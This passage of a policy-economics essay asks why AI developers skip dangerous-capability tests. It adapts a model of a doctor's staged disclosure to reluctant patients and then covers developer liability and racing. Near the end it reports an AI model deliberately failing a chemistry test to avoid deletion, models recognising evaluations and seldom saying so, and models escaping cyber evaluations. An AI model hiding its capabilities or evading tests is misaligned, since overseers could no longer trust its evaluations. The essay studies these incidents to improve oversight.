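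Cost explains the pattern of missing tests fairly well. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers called the lack of human uplift trials, which are among the most demanding tests to run, "a big threat vector". Even xAI, which reported far less than the leading companies, ran some question sets on biology and chemistry. If dread were the main reason, companies would probably also avoid cheap tests that might give frightening results. But cost is a poor excuse for a large company that reports no dangerous-capability tests.

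Other tests are too dangerous to run in full. OpenAI called the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 an "unprecedented cyber incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*), but CSIS reports that other advanced models have since escaped from controlled cyber evaluations. CSIS argues that tests can't safely reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises perfectly, and that after these failures developers shouldn't try. A company may therefore run a weaker test out of caution.

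A company may also think that testing is someone else's job. Mistral, which lets anyone download its models, complained to Axios that the institute's index penalises this approach. It argued that businesses decide how to adapt and use its models, and can add the safety controls they need. This could be a sincere reason for Mistral to do less testing itself. But an attacker can download the same model without adding any controls, and Mistral can't take it back. Mistral therefore has more reason than most developers to find out what a model can do before releasing it.

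### Telling dread from strategy

Privately offering a company's leaders a finished test result is the most direct way to measure dread, and it would also help rule out the other motives. If nobody recorded that the leaders had looked, and they had no duty to report the result or act on it, neither a wish to save money nor a fear of lost sales, lawsuits, costly promises or competitors would give them a reason to refuse.

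The leaders would have to believe the offer, however. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the government can find out what a firm knows by compelling testimony and demanding documents. A cautious lawyer might advise the leaders to refuse, in case someone later asks them under oath what they saw. Employees might also leak the result. A refusal would therefore be weaker evidence that the leaders dread the result than an acceptance would be that they don't.

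A manager might also refuse to look because he knows he would feel obliged to delay the model if the result were bad. This reason doesn't fit neatly under either heading, since he may not be worried about feeling frightened or sad, and nobody else would be forcing him to act. An interviewer could ask whether he would look at the result once it was too late to change the decision. If he only wanted to keep his options open, he should be willing to.

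Some changes in testing wouldn't help distinguish the motives. If safeguards became cheaper, a strategic company would test more because a bad result would cost it less. A frightened founder might also test more, just as Kőszegi's patient is more willing to hear a diagnosis if there is a better treatment. So if testing increased after companies weakened their frameworks, this wouldn't prove that they had avoided tests for strategic reasons.

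A change in the rules on publication would better distinguish strategy from dread. If the law required companies to publish results but let them decide whether to test, strategic companies would probably test less, while dread alone would give companies no new reason to cut back. In practice, a new law might also require testing, which would hide the difference.

When outsiders have learned what happened inside a company, they have usually found that it knew more than it had made public. xAI's adviser said the company had run tests before it published any results, and Anthropic showed METR evidence that it didn't want the public to see. This looks more like strategy, or ordinary commercial secrecy, than dread of finding out. But the known cases overrepresent companies that ran tests, because only those companies have hidden results that can leak.

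The table lists what we would expect from a developer with a single motive, though real companies may have several at once. The "strategy" column covers fears about customers, courts, safety commitments and rivals.

| What an investigator could observe | If the motive is dread | If the motive is strategy | If the motive is cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders can see a finished result for free, in private, with no record and no duty to report or act | Some refuse | They look | They look |
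| Leaders must pay a small sum to avoid seeing that private result | Some pay | Nobody pays | Nobody pays |
| An outsider pays for a test, but the company must publish the result | Some refuse | Many refuse | They accept |
| The law stops requiring companies to publish results | Little change in testing | More testing, mostly in private | Little change in testing |
| Which tests the company skips | Those with the most upsetting possible results | Those most likely to create evidence, trigger duties or inform rivals | Those that need the most money, time or staff |
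| What leaders know when the company has published nothing | Little, because they didn't look | Often a good deal, because they tested and kept quiet | Little about anything that is expensive to test |

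## How can staged disclosure bring a reluctant patient to take a test?

If a patient avoids a test out of dread, a doctor may be able to persuade him to take it just by changing what he believes. Chen works out how much a doctor can do to persuade a patient who would otherwise refuse a free test, when she can use only true information but can choose when to give it.

### The doctor's plan

The test settles whether the patient is sick, and the doctor's disclosures are only about his untreated prospect (how he would fare if he were sick and had no treatment), which is either good or dire. Events follow this order:

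1. The doctor announces a plan for everything she will disclose, and the patient knows she will keep to it.
2. She makes her first disclosure about the untreated prospect.
3. He takes the test or refuses it.
4. She makes her second disclosure, which can differ depending on whether he tested positive or refused.
5. He lives for a while with what he now believes, and feels hope or dread accordingly.
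6. If he tested positive, he decides whether to have treatment. A patient who refused the test can't have it.

A patient who tests negative will certainly end up healthy, so the second disclosure matters only for the other two outcomes. The doctor wants to maximise the patient's chance of health, while the patient also cares about the burden of treatment and how he feels in step 5.

The numbers in the rest of this section are invented for illustration. The patient has an even chance of being sick. If he is sick and has treatment, his chance of ending up healthy is 95%. Without treatment, it is 90% if his prospect is good and zero if it is dire. He starts out 80% sure that his prospect is good. His feelings follow the same square-root curve as in the earlier example of the frightened man, so living with a chance v of being healthy is worth √v to him.

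The burden of treatment, c, covers its pain and expense. Chen measures it on the same scale as the chance of health, so a burden of 0.60 is as bad for the patient as a fall of 60 percentage points in that chance. These are large burdens, but they make the effects easy to see.

### Two decisions to influence

The doctor has to get the patient to accept both the test and the treatment, and news that makes the patient more willing to accept one can make them less willing to accept the other.

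Treatment is the simpler decision. Write μ for the probability he gives to the good prospect, p(μ) for his resulting chance of health if he is sick and untreated, and p̄ for his chance with treatment. After a positive test, he accepts treatment if

p̄ − c ≥ p(μ).

In the example p(μ) is 0.9μ. If the burden is 0.60, treatment is worth 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35 to the patient, so he accepts it only if p(μ) is below 0.35, which means μ is below about 0.39. If the burden is 0.80, μ has to be below about 0.17. At his starting belief of 0.8 he would turn treatment down either way, so the doctor needs him to be pessimistic when he decides.

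His decision about the test depends on what he expects to hear afterwards. With α for his chance of not being sick and E for the average over the messages he might hear, he takes the test if

E[α + (1 − α)φ(max{p̄ − c, p(μ)})] ≥ E[φ(α + (1 − α)p(μ))].

The left side is the value of testing. With probability α the patient learns that he is well, which is worth 1. Otherwise he learns that he is sick and anticipates the better of treatment and no treatment, given what the doctor has told him. The right side is the value of refusing. He never finds out whether he is sick, so what he anticipates is an average of the two possibilities. The doctor controls the messages on both sides.

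### The whole truth as a threat

The doctor will want to make refusing the test as unattractive as possible. She does this by promising that any patient who refuses will hear the whole truth about how he is likely to fare without treatment.

Suppose the man in the example refuses and hears nothing more. His chance of health is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.72 = 0.86, and living with that chance is worth √0.86, or 0.927. If the doctor tells him the truth instead, he has an 80% chance of learning that his overall chance is 95% and a 20% chance of learning that it is only 50%. On average that is worth 0.8 × √0.95 + 0.2 × √0.5 = 0.921. He can't use the information because he has given up the chance of treatment, so it only unsettles him.

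In an early version of the paper, Chen calls this "punitive revelation". It reverses the usual advice in theories of persuasion over time, such as Ely and Szydlowski's *Moving the goalposts* (2020), where the sender punishes disobedience by withholding information the receiver values. Under punitive revelation, the sender instead discloses the information, which punishes a patient who dreads it and can no longer act on it.

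The threat reduces the value of refusing by only 0.006, but it turns out to be decisive for the most frightened patients.

### What the worst news would make him do

Much now depends on how the patient would react if he were certain that his prospect was dire. Write pL for his chance of health in that case, if he were sick and untreated. Taking the test would give him a probability α of learning that he is well, and otherwise he would go on to treatment, so the test would be worth α + (1 − α)φ(p̄ − c). If he refused, his overall chance of health would be α + (1 − α)pL, and he would live with that. He takes the test if

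α + (1 − α)φ(p̄ − c) ≥ φ(α + (1 − α)pL).

Chen calls him fear-reactive if this holds and fear-avoidant if it doesn't. The worst news makes a fear-reactive patient go to the clinic and a fear-avoidant one stay home.

In the example, refusing the test is worth √0.5, or 0.707. With a burden of 0.60, the test is worth 0.5 + 0.5 × √0.35 = 0.796, so the man is fear-reactive. With a burden of 0.80, it is worth only 0.694, so he is fear-avoidant. He becomes fear-avoidant at a burden of about 0.778.

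The fear-avoidant man refuses the test because he would rather keep his even chance of being well than find out for certain. Treatment would be worthwhile even at a burden of 0.80, since it would leave him with 0.15 instead of nothing. Someone who knew the prospect was dire but felt no dread would take the free test.

His chance of being sick also matters. With a burden of 0.80, the same man would be fear-reactive if his chance of being well were below about 40%, because someone who is probably sick has less hope to lose by finding out. So fear-avoidant people are those who worry about a frightening disease but think they may well not have it.

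### A warning before the test

The best plan for a fear-reactive patient is what Chen calls warning-in-advance. The doctor gives her bad news before the test and adds nothing after a positive result.

If the burden is 0.60 and there are 100 patients like the one in the example, 80 with a good prospect and 20 with a dire one, the doctor warns all 20 dire cases and about 10 of the other 80. She tells the remaining 70 that their prospect is good. A patient who hears the warning knows that about a third of those warned have a good prospect, so his belief that his own is good falls from 0.8 to about 0.33. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example uses the same device.

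Two conditions limit how many extra patients she can warn. A patient accepts treatment only if μ is at most 0.39. He accepts the test only if its value, 0.796, is at least the value of refusing and hearing the truth, 0.707 + 0.268μ, so μ must be at most 0.331. The second limit is tighter, so she stops at 0.331, and about 30% of patients hear the warning.

Everyone who hears it takes the test, and those who turn out to be sick, including every sick patient with a dire prospect, accept treatment. The other 70% learn that their prospect is good and skip the test. A sick patient's average chance of health is 91.5%, compared with 72% if the doctor had said nothing and the patient had refused the test.

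The doctor doesn't need to hold back any news until after the test. Suppose she planned to give some patients bad news only after a positive result. That news would have to make them pessimistic enough to accept treatment, and in the best such plan it would also make them pessimistic enough to want the test. If she told them beforehand, they would therefore still take the test and, if it were positive, accept treatment.

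This policy looks manipulative, and it is bad for some patients. If a sick man with a good prospect hears the warning, he gets treatment that raises his chance of health from 90% to 95% but imposes a burden equivalent to 60 points. By his own reckoning, he would be much better off knowing the truth. The doctor accepts this because she considers only his health.

The extra warnings help very little. If the doctor told all 100 patients the truth before the test, the 20 dire cases would still take it, and the average chance of health for the sick would be 91.0%. The warnings raise that by half a percentage point. The gain would be larger if treatment did more for patients with a good prospect, but in this example a doctor who disliked misleading anyone could drop the warnings with almost no harm to her patients' health.

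The threat to patients who refuse the test adds even less here. If the doctor could speak only before the test, she would have to make her warning slightly more accurate and give it to 28% of patients instead of 30%, but every dire case would still get treatment.

### Why words before the test can't move the fear-avoidant

Raising the burden to 0.80 makes the man fear-avoidant. If the doctor speaks only before the test, nothing she says will persuade him to take it.

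If her message leaves him pessimistic, with μ at or below 0.17, he would accept treatment after a positive test, so the test would be useful. But taking it would be worth only 0.694 to him, while refusing it is worth at least 0.707 even if he is sure of the worst. If her message leaves him more hopeful, he would turn down treatment even if he were sick, so the test could not change what he does. It would only replace an average with one certainty or the other, and because φ is concave, he prefers the average.

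Every message she could choose, including the whole truth, has one of these two effects. So frightening him further doesn't help here, although it worked well at a burden of 0.60.

### Comfort after the test

The doctor can also use the second disclosure to encourage testing. She can change how a positive test will feel by promising what she will say after it. The table compares four promises, assuming that she says nothing before the test and tells the whole truth to anyone who refuses it.

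| What she promises to do after a positive test | Value of testing | Value of refusing | Does he take the test? | Dire cases who get treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing more | 0.924 | 0.921 | Yes | None |
| Give partly reassuring information | 0.921 | 0.921 | Yes, just | 61% |
| Tell the whole truth | 0.918 | 0.921 | No | None |
| Warn as many as will then accept treatment | 0.907 | 0.921 | No | None |

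If the doctor promises not to tell the patient the result, he takes the test. But he then believes he has a 72% chance of recovering on his own, so he declines treatment and the test achieves nothing. If she promises to tell him the result whatever it is, he expects too much bad news and doesn't take the test.

If the doctor stays silent, the patient is better off by 0.003 than if he refuses the test, so she can give some bad news before refusing becomes the better choice for him. Chen shows that she should give it only to patients whose prospect is dire. Any patient who hears bad news will choose treatment and feel equally low, whether he thinks a good prospect is impossible or merely unlikely. Giving bad news to patients with a good prospect would therefore cause more distress without reaching any more of the dire cases.

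All the other patients hear a reassuring message. Write h for the belief it leaves them with. Beliefs have to average to the prior, so the patient expects to hear reassurance with probability 0.8/h, and he is just willing to take the test if

(1 − 0.8/h) × 0.694 + (0.8/h) × (0.5 + 0.5√(0.9h)) = 0.921.

She wants the solution h ≈ 0.911. Among 100 patients who test positive, about 88 hear the reassuring message, of whom 80 have a good prospect and eight don't. The other 12, all dire cases, hear the bad news and accept treatment.

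Chen calls this committed comfort, or an "information greenhouse", because it keeps the patient warm after the cold news of the test. The doctor doesn't lie, at least in the sense that the patient knows her rule and correctly concludes that his prospect is 91% likely to be good. She makes the reassuring message as convincing as she can while still getting him to take the test. To make it more convincing, she would have to tell the truth to more patients with dire prospects, and he would then refuse the test.

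The average chance of health for a sick patient rises from 72% to 84%, and honesty could not have achieved any of that improvement for this patient. But eight of the 20 patients with dire cases take the test, learn that they are sick, and then decline the only treatment that could have saved them, because of the same reassurance that persuaded them to take the test.

### Where the comfort works

The promise has to suit what the patient already believes. In this example, the doctor should say nothing before the test if the patient initially puts the probability of the good prospect between about 0.62 and 0.83. Outside that range, she uses the first disclosure to bring as many patients as possible into it.

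Suppose a patient starts with 0.9 confidence that his prospect is good. The doctor tells about 41% of such patients outright that their prospect is good, and they skip the test. The others' confidence falls to 0.83, and they take the test because of the comfort she has promised.

The outcome is worse if the patient starts out believing there is a 0.4 chance that his prospect is not dire. Out of 100 such patients, 60 have a dire prospect. The doctor tells about 36 of these 60 the truth before the test, knowing that they will refuse it, so that the other 64 patients can be more hopeful. Those 64 take the test. Among the sick, about half of the remaining dire cases then hear the bad news and accept treatment, and the others hear reassurance. Only a fifth of all the sick patients with a dire prospect get treatment, which is still better than none.

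Comfort also works only if a good prospect gives an untreated patient a high enough chance, which is at least about 80% with the other numbers unchanged. If the chance were 50% instead of 90%, no plan would persuade the fear-avoidant man to take the test, whatever he believed at the start. This is why Chen finds that if any plan works for the fear-avoidant, the best one is committed comfort.

### Why the comfort has to be a promise

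Once the patient has taken the test, the doctor no longer needs to reward him for it. Of the 100 patients who now know they are sick, 20 will not recover without treatment. Under her plan, the doctor reassures eight of those 20. If she told everyone the truth instead, all 20 would accept treatment and the average chance of health would rise from 84% to 91%. A few extra warnings could raise it slightly further.

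A doctor who cares about health would break her promise here, and a patient who understands this will expect her to. A test followed by bad news is worth 0.907 to him and refusing is worth 0.921, so he refuses. Chen proves that when the doctor cannot commit, no fear-avoidant patient takes the test, and lives are lost because she is free to do what is best at the last moment.

Warning-in-advance doesn't have this problem. If a warned patient tests positive, he already wants treatment, so the doctor has no reason to say anything else. If he refuses the test, he can't have treatment, and his health will be the same whatever she tells him. She therefore neither gains nor loses by telling him the truth as she had threatened. A kind doctor might keep quiet instead, but that would hardly matter for the fear-reactive man, since she could persuade him almost as well without the threat.

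The plan fails for the fear-avoidant man if he can refuse the test and hear nothing, because refusing would then be worth 0.927 to him, more than the 0.924 he gets from taking the test even when the doctor promises complete silence. So patients must believe that the doctor will do two unpleasant things: withhold the truth from some people it could save, and press it on others who can't use it.

### Dread compared with an ordinary cost

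Chen checks how much of this depends on dread by considering a patient who feels none but finds the test physically burdensome, for instance because it hurts. This patient's φ is a straight line, and the best plan then never includes comfort.

This patient doesn't mind knowing the truth, so telling him after a refusal doesn't punish him. Partly reassuring information doesn't reward him either, because he values what the doctor says only for helping him decide about treatment, and the whole truth helps him most. To make the test more attractive, the doctor should promise to tell him more if he takes it.

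A warning can still persuade the reluctant patient to take the test. Suppose the burden of treatment is 0.80, as before, and the burden of the test is 0.05. If the doctor warns roughly 21% of patients, including all the dire cases, everyone she warns will take the test. But if the burden of the test is more than 0.075, no information will persuade him. Even a patient who was sure of a dire prospect would have only a 50% chance of being sick, and treatment would gain him 0.15 if he were, so the test can't be worth more than 0.075 to him.

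Committing to comfort the patient can therefore be the best plan only when the patient's reason for avoiding the test is psychological. If the real deterrent were pain or expense and the doctor mistook it for dread, promising comfort would make the test less attractive, because she would be offering vague advice to someone who wanted clear advice.

### A patient who can refuse to listen

So far the patient has been able to refuse the test, but he has had to hear whatever the doctor decides to tell him, even when she is using it against him. This is a strong assumption. Committed comfort improves the fear-avoidant man's health but leaves him worse off by his own standards, with 0.921 instead of the 0.927 he would have had if he had never met her.

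A fear-avoidant patient will refuse the consultation if he can, and Chen proves that no plan can prevent this. A useful plan must sometimes lead to treatment. When it does, the patient gets less than he would from refusing the test while facing the worst possible prospect (0.694 against 0.707 in the example). Otherwise, he gets at most what he would have got by refusing the test. On average, then, he does worse than someone who learns the same things about his prospect but always refuses the test. That person dislikes information he can't use, so he does no better than someone who skips the consultation.

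The doctor can still persuade some fear-reactive patients, but she has to make the consultation worth attending. In the example with a burden of 0.60, she does this by giving fewer false warnings. She warns roughly 26% of patients instead of 30%, and all the dire cases still take the test. Because the patient is free to leave, the doctor is more honest with him, and his health barely suffers.

A promise of complete honesty can frighten a patient into staying away. Suppose the burden is 0.75, so the patient is only just fear-reactive, and he gives the two prospects equal odds. If the doctor promises to tell him the whole truth before the test, seeing her is worth 0.849 to him and staying at home is worth 0.851. She can close this gap by holding back some of the bad news. Of 100 such patients, 50 are dire cases, and she tells about 31 of those the truth. They take the test, and those who are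 sick accept treatment. She tells the other 69 that their prospect is probably good, and they skip the test.

Chen calls this precautionary comfort. It resembles committed comfort but comes before the test, and its purpose is to get the patient to come in for the test. The 19 dire cases who hear reassurance never find out whether they are sick. With the same burden, no plan would lead to treatment if the patient started out more than about 60% sure that his prospect was good, because he would have too much hope to risk by coming in.

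These plans also require the doctor to commit to them in advance. Once the patient has sat down, she would prefer to switch to the stronger warning she uses on patients who have to listen, and if he expects that, he won't come. In a September 2024 version of the paper, Chen concluded that the plans for voluntary consultations worked without commitment, but in a later version Chen proves that any such plan that conveys information requires it. This leaves fewer options for a doctor whose promises nobody can enforce, because the only plans that work without commitment are doing nothing and warning a patient who can't walk away.

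### What the doctor would have to know

All these results assume that the doctor knows exactly how her patient feels about bad news, and small differences in his feelings can change the best plan a lot. In the fear-avoidant example, replacing the square root with φ(v) = v^0.4 describes a slightly more frightened man. If the doctor offers him the plan designed for the square root, he refuses the test and nobody gets treatment. She can persuade him only with a gentler plan, which gets about 46% of the dire cases treated instead of 61%. If instead φ(v) = v^0.6, the man is slightly less frightened than in the original example and just barely fear-reactive, so she should warn him before the test.

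A doctor could hardly measure a patient's dread that precisely. She could leave some margin for error by promising more comfort than she thinks he needs, but she would then reassure more dire cases. The margin here is only 0.003, so she could easily get it wrong.

Staged disclosure is also assumed to involve a test that takes neither money nor effort. This is sometimes realistic, as *Information Avoidance and Medical Screening* reports that some villagers in the Chinese experiment refused such a test. But many patients have to take a morning off work. In the fear-avoidant example, if the inconvenience were worth just 0.004, on a scale where certain health is worth 1, no disclosure plan could persuade the patient to take the test, whatever the patient believed beforehand. A clinic might do more good by making the test easier to get to, so that promising comfort could make a difference.

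In the model, the test is also perfectly accurate, and the patient's prospect without treatment has only two possible values. A real patient could hope that a positive result was a mistake, and a real prognosis might lie anywhere between dire and good. Chen separately considers a different remedy, in which the doctor chooses how much the test result itself reveals rather than what else to tell the patient.

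Chen cites experiments in which people avoid news when their prospects are poor but want it when their prospects are good. With a curve that fits this pattern, the best plan no longer tells a fear-reactive patient anything before the test, and any warning comes afterwards. A fear-avoidant patient who is optimistic enough about his prospect will take the test partly out of curiosity. Telling him everything may no longer be the worst threat, because some optimistic patients would find it more painful to be told nothing.

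The best plan also depends on what the doctor's information is about. If both doctor and patient know the untreated prospect but only the doctor knows how well treatment works, threatening to reveal the truth after a refusal is useless, because a patient who refuses the test can't have the treatment and its success rate doesn't affect him. In Chen's analysis, the best plan is then to encourage the patient before the test and say nothing afterwards. Suppose an untreated patient has no chance of recovery, treatment with a burden of 0.50 gives him either a 90% or a 30% chance, and the two are equally likely. The doctor can tell about 81% of patients that treatment will probably work, and they will all take the test. Nearly two in five of them have only the 30% chance, and they go through a treatment they would have declined if they had known.

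The theory also leaves out the rules doctors work under. Chen acknowledges that ethical guidelines often forbid a doctor to conceal what she knows, and suggests using the best plan as a benchmark for judging how many patients the actual rules deter. In the fear-avoidant example, a rule that the doctor must always tell the whole truth after a positive test would keep the man from taking the test, and would reduce his average chance of health, if he is sick, from the benchmark's 84% to 72%. For the fear-reactive man, a duty to tell the truth before the test would reduce that chance by half a percentage point.

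The paper contains no experiment, so it is an open question whether real patients would respond this way. Chen points to a 2024 experiment by Du and Shahriar on Ely and Szydlowski's theory, in which a sender also uses promised information to reward effort. The plan that was best in theory was less useful than expected, because people's choices also depended on their concern for others. Similarly, a patient might take a test for his family's sake even if he dreaded the result, or refuse to cooperate with a doctor who threatened to tell him the truth.

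## What changes when a developer takes the patient's place?

Chen's patient suffers all the harm to his health. If an AI model helps someone carry out an attack, its developer suffers only part of the harm, and strangers suffer the rest. This is the most important difference between the two cases because it determines whether a regulator's information can affect what the developer does at all.

We can extend the theory by adding λ, the share of the total harm that falls on the developer. This extension is an illustration with invented numbers and doesn't appear in Chen's paper.

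### A developer that bears part of the harm

For a developer with a hazardous model, p is now the chance that the world escapes serious harm if the model goes out without safeguards, p̄ the chance if it has them, and c their cost. The developer bears only the share λ of any harm, so a release without safeguards is worth 1 − λ(1 − p) to it, and a release with safeguards is worth 1 − λ(1 − p̄) − c. After a bad test result, it adopts safeguards if

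λ(p̄ − p) ≥ c.

The developer pays the full cost of the safeguards but gets only part of the benefit. Bad news about background risk lowers p, which makes safeguards more attractive, but true information can't lower p below pL, the worst possibility. If λ, the developer's share of the benefit, is below c/(p̄ − pL), no disclosure will lead it to adopt safeguards.

In the earlier example with a burden of 0.60, a dire background risk means that a hazardous model is certain to cause serious harm without safeguards, and that safeguards have a 95% chance of preventing it. The cutoff is therefore 0.60 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.63.

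Above the cutoff, the developer would use safeguards if it knew the worst, but it might still refuse the test. With α for the chance that the model is harmless, the condition for being fear-reactive becomes

α + (1 − α)φ(1 − λ(1 − p̄) − c) ≥ φ(1 − λ(1 − α)(1 − pL)).

If the model has a 50% chance of being harmless and the square-root curve is the same, this holds when λ is at least 0.71. The table shows what a regulator could achieve with a developer that is initially 80% sure the background risk is low.

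| Share of harm borne (λ) | Value of testing, if sure of the worst | Value of refusing, if sure of the worst | Best plan | Hazardous models that get safeguards when the risk is dire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.796 | 0.707 | Warn before the test | All |
| 0.80 | 0.800 | 0.775 | Warn before the test | All |
| 0.70 | 0.802 | 0.806 | Comfort after the test | 67% |
| 0.68 | 0.802 | 0.812 | Comfort after the test | 43% |
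| 0.65 | 0.803 | 0.822 | Comfort after the test | 24% |
| 0.60 | 0.816 | 0.837 | None leads to safeguards | None |

As the share falls, the developer has less to lose by refusing to test. Testing becomes hardly any more attractive, because the main cost of a bad result is the safeguards, which the developer still pays for in full.

A developer that felt no dread would take a free test and act on the result at any share above 0.63. Dread therefore changes the outcome only when the share is between 0.63 and 0.71, and this range narrows as safeguards get cheaper.

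| Burden of safeguards | Share needed before any information can help | Share needed for a warning to work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

This fits Kőszegi's result that anxious patients rarely avoid small pieces of useful news. When safeguards are cheap, even a developer with a small stake gains from using them, and news about a small stake isn't very frightening. Dread can stop a developer from testing only if safeguards are extremely expensive and the developer bears most of the harm.

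### How large is the share?

The cutoff of 0.63, which seems impossibly high for a company, comes from assuming that safeguards cost 60% as much as the harm itself. Suppose instead that an attack would do $1 trillion of harm, and that the developer could make it one percentage point less likely by spending $2 billion on safeguards. The safeguards would prevent $10 billion of harm on average, so the developer would adopt them if it bore at least a fifth of the harm.

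Suppose the company is worth $100 billion. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they have invested, so they bear at most a tenth of the harm. Safeguards cost $2 billion and save shareholders $1 billion on average, so the company doesn't adopt them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies how to regulate AI whose dangers are uncertain. In an earlier version, Guerreiro and colleagues stress that limited liability makes it hard to correct developers' incentives by taxing the harm they do.

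Shareholders, unlike a patient, have a limit on what they can lose, and this limited liability also affects which warnings work. If the regulator reveals that the attack would do $3 trillion of harm, the shareholders still can't lose more than $100 billion, so they have no new reason to pay for safeguards. If it reveals that safeguards would make the attack three percentage points less likely, the company adopts them because they save the shareholders $3 billion on average.

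However, a developer can make good decisions without bearing all the harm. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) point out in *AI Safety and Competition* that a company also gets only part of the benefit of its product. In their model of a single company, it releases the product at the best time for society if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefit. If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, that share is a quarter, and a company that bore all the harm would be too cautious. The λ condition above counts only the developer's own costs, so it leaves out what customers lose when safeguards delay a useful product.

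The best reply to the limited-liability argument is that executives, not shareholders, decide whether to test a model. Executives could lose their reputations, their life's work and perhaps their freedom, and in a pandemic they could lose their families. They may also care about strangers. The company's market value includes none of this, so λ could be much higher than the financial calculation suggests.

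I find this reply persuasive for the worst catastrophes, but some of the personal harm depends on what the executives knew. Suppose they would bear half the harm if they had never tested the model and three quarters if they had, because courts and the public would blame them more for a danger they knew about. With a burden of 0.60 and a dire background risk, testing is worth 0.801 to them and refusing is worth 0.866, so they refuse, and would do so even if they felt no dread. If they would bear three quarters of the harm either way, refusing would be worth only 0.791 and they would test. So personal liability encourages testing only if executives can't reduce their liability by staying ignorant.

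The people who care most may also not make the decisions. Choi and colleagues cite the resignation letter of Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic in February 2026. He wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". This is one man's account, and the quoted passage doesn't mention any skipped test, but it illustrates how a company can act as if its share of the harm were lower than its employees feel it is.

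### Testing while rivals move ahead

Unlike a patient who takes a week to get tested, a developer that takes time to test may lose customers to a rival that releases first.

Choi and colleagues model this with two companies and two periods. Each company can release its product at once, or spend the first period testing it and release it in the second if the test finds nothing wrong. A safe product earns a profit, while an unsafe one causes a catastrophe, and the company pays for only part of the damage before withdrawing the product. If only one company releases in the first period, it keeps more than half of the market afterwards.

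Suppose each product has a 40% chance of being unsafe, and there is a 48% chance that both are safe. Serving the whole market with a safe product earns 1 per period, and a company with a head start keeps 70% of the market. An unsafe product costs 1.6 in liability, which the companies share if both release at once. The test is free and never wrong. The table shows one company's expected profit, calculated from the equations in the paper.

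| | Rival tests first | Rival releases at once |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests first | 0.360 | 0.264 |
| Company releases at once | 0.416 | 0.340 |

Both companies would be better off if both tested. But each earns more by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does, so both skip the test even though it is free and perfect, neither dreads the result, and both would act on it.

The outcome depends on how the value of a head start compares with the first-period loss from releasing untested. The head start is worth the chance that both products are safe times the extra market share, or 0.48 × 0.2 = 0.096. The loss is 0.4 × 1.6 − 0.6 = 0.04. If the head start is worth more than the loss, as it is here, both companies release immediately without testing. If it is worth less than half the loss, both test. In between, each company does whatever it expects the other to do. If both then release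 untested, Choi and colleagues call the result a race driven by "fear of missing out".

In this example, a liability of 1.8 puts the companies in the middle range, and at 2.0 both test. A regulator's news about background risk could have the same effect as a change in liability, since a company that thinks harm is more likely also expects to pay more for it. A warning that raised the expected cost from 1.6 to 2.0 would end the race, and reassurance that lowered it from 2.0 to 1.6 would start one. The regulator would also have to consider every company that hears the news, whereas a doctor talks to one patient.

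The race gets worse when the companies' products are more similar. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so a company that waits is more likely to face an established competitor. But if the products are very similar and the available test is poor, a company may instead wait for its rival to release and learn about its own product from the outcome rather than from its own test, while the public bears the risk.

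A test also has to be good enough to be worth waiting for. Choi and colleagues show that, for a single company that values both periods equally, a test makes no difference if it catches fewer than half of unsafe products, because releasing the product reveals for certain whether it is safe. If the liability is 2 and the other numbers stay the same, the company earns an average of 0.40 by releasing at once, 0.12 by waiting for a test that catches 40% of unsafe products, and 0.52 by waiting for one that catches 90%.

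That result assumes that the company can withdraw a dangerous product after one period. If the harm continued, as it might with an AI model that anyone can download, releasing at once would lose 0.40 on average and even the weak test would be worthwhile. The result also assumes that a test takes as long as a whole period of sales. OpenAI's evaluation of Astra took several days, so a real developer may lose much less by testing, although the safeguards that follow can take far longer.

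In a second model of the race, even a developer that would suffer the full harm has reason to be reckless. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build AI that could match or exceed people at a wide range of intellectual tasks. The companies divide limited resources between speed and safety, and put more into speed as the number of competitors rises. Above a critical number, they keep racing even though they expect success to do them more harm than good.

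In a summary by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026), Dziuda explains that this is because a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so the company may as well try to win.

This weakens the argument that executives will be careful because they have so much to lose. Their incentive to be careful depends on how much of the harm they can prevent by doing so. Suppose a developer would bear all the harm, but there is a 40% chance that a rival will cause the same catastrophe anyway. The developer's safeguards help only in the other 60% of cases. With a dire background risk, the benefit of the safeguards falls from 0.95 to 0.57. That is less than their burden of 0.60, so the developer doesn't adopt them.

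Neither model proves that AI companies are in such a race. OpenAI and Anthropic have both slowed some of their training for safety, which a company wouldn't do if speed were all that mattered. According to UChicago Harris, a company that convincingly commits to slowing down should lead its competitors to slow down too, so even a selfish company would have reason to show some restraint.

### Tests that cost money and miss things

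A small inconvenience was enough to make the comfort plan fail for the patient, and an even smaller one is enough here. For a developer with a share of 0.68, if testing carries a burden of just 0.002 in staff time or delay, no disclosure plan will persuade it to test, whatever it believed beforehand.

Real evaluations cost much more than a patient's trip to a clinic. In *Regulation and Responsible Innovation*, Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2025) point out that when companies look for harm, they use resources they could have used to innovate. They find that in some cases it is best for regulators to do all the looking.

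Chen's test is also never wrong, but an evaluation can miss a capability even if the testers try hard, because a model, unlike a disease, may recognise the test and hold back. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, describes a 2025 experiment in which OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high-scoring models would be deleted. The model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing score.

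The experiment shows that a model can hide a capability, but not how often models do so without such an obvious reason. More recent figures suggest that models have at least become better at recognising tests. When the UK's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the model correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. It disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%.

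A test that misses some hazards is slightly less frightening. If it catches 70% of hazardous models and never raises a false alarm, the developer in the example becomes fear-reactive at a share of about 0.70 instead of 0.71. That small reduction in fear doesn't justify using a weaker test, because 30% of hazardous models pass and are released without safeguards. A developer that believes its models are good at hiding dangerous capabilities may also reasonably place little value on a clean result and skip the test for that reason.

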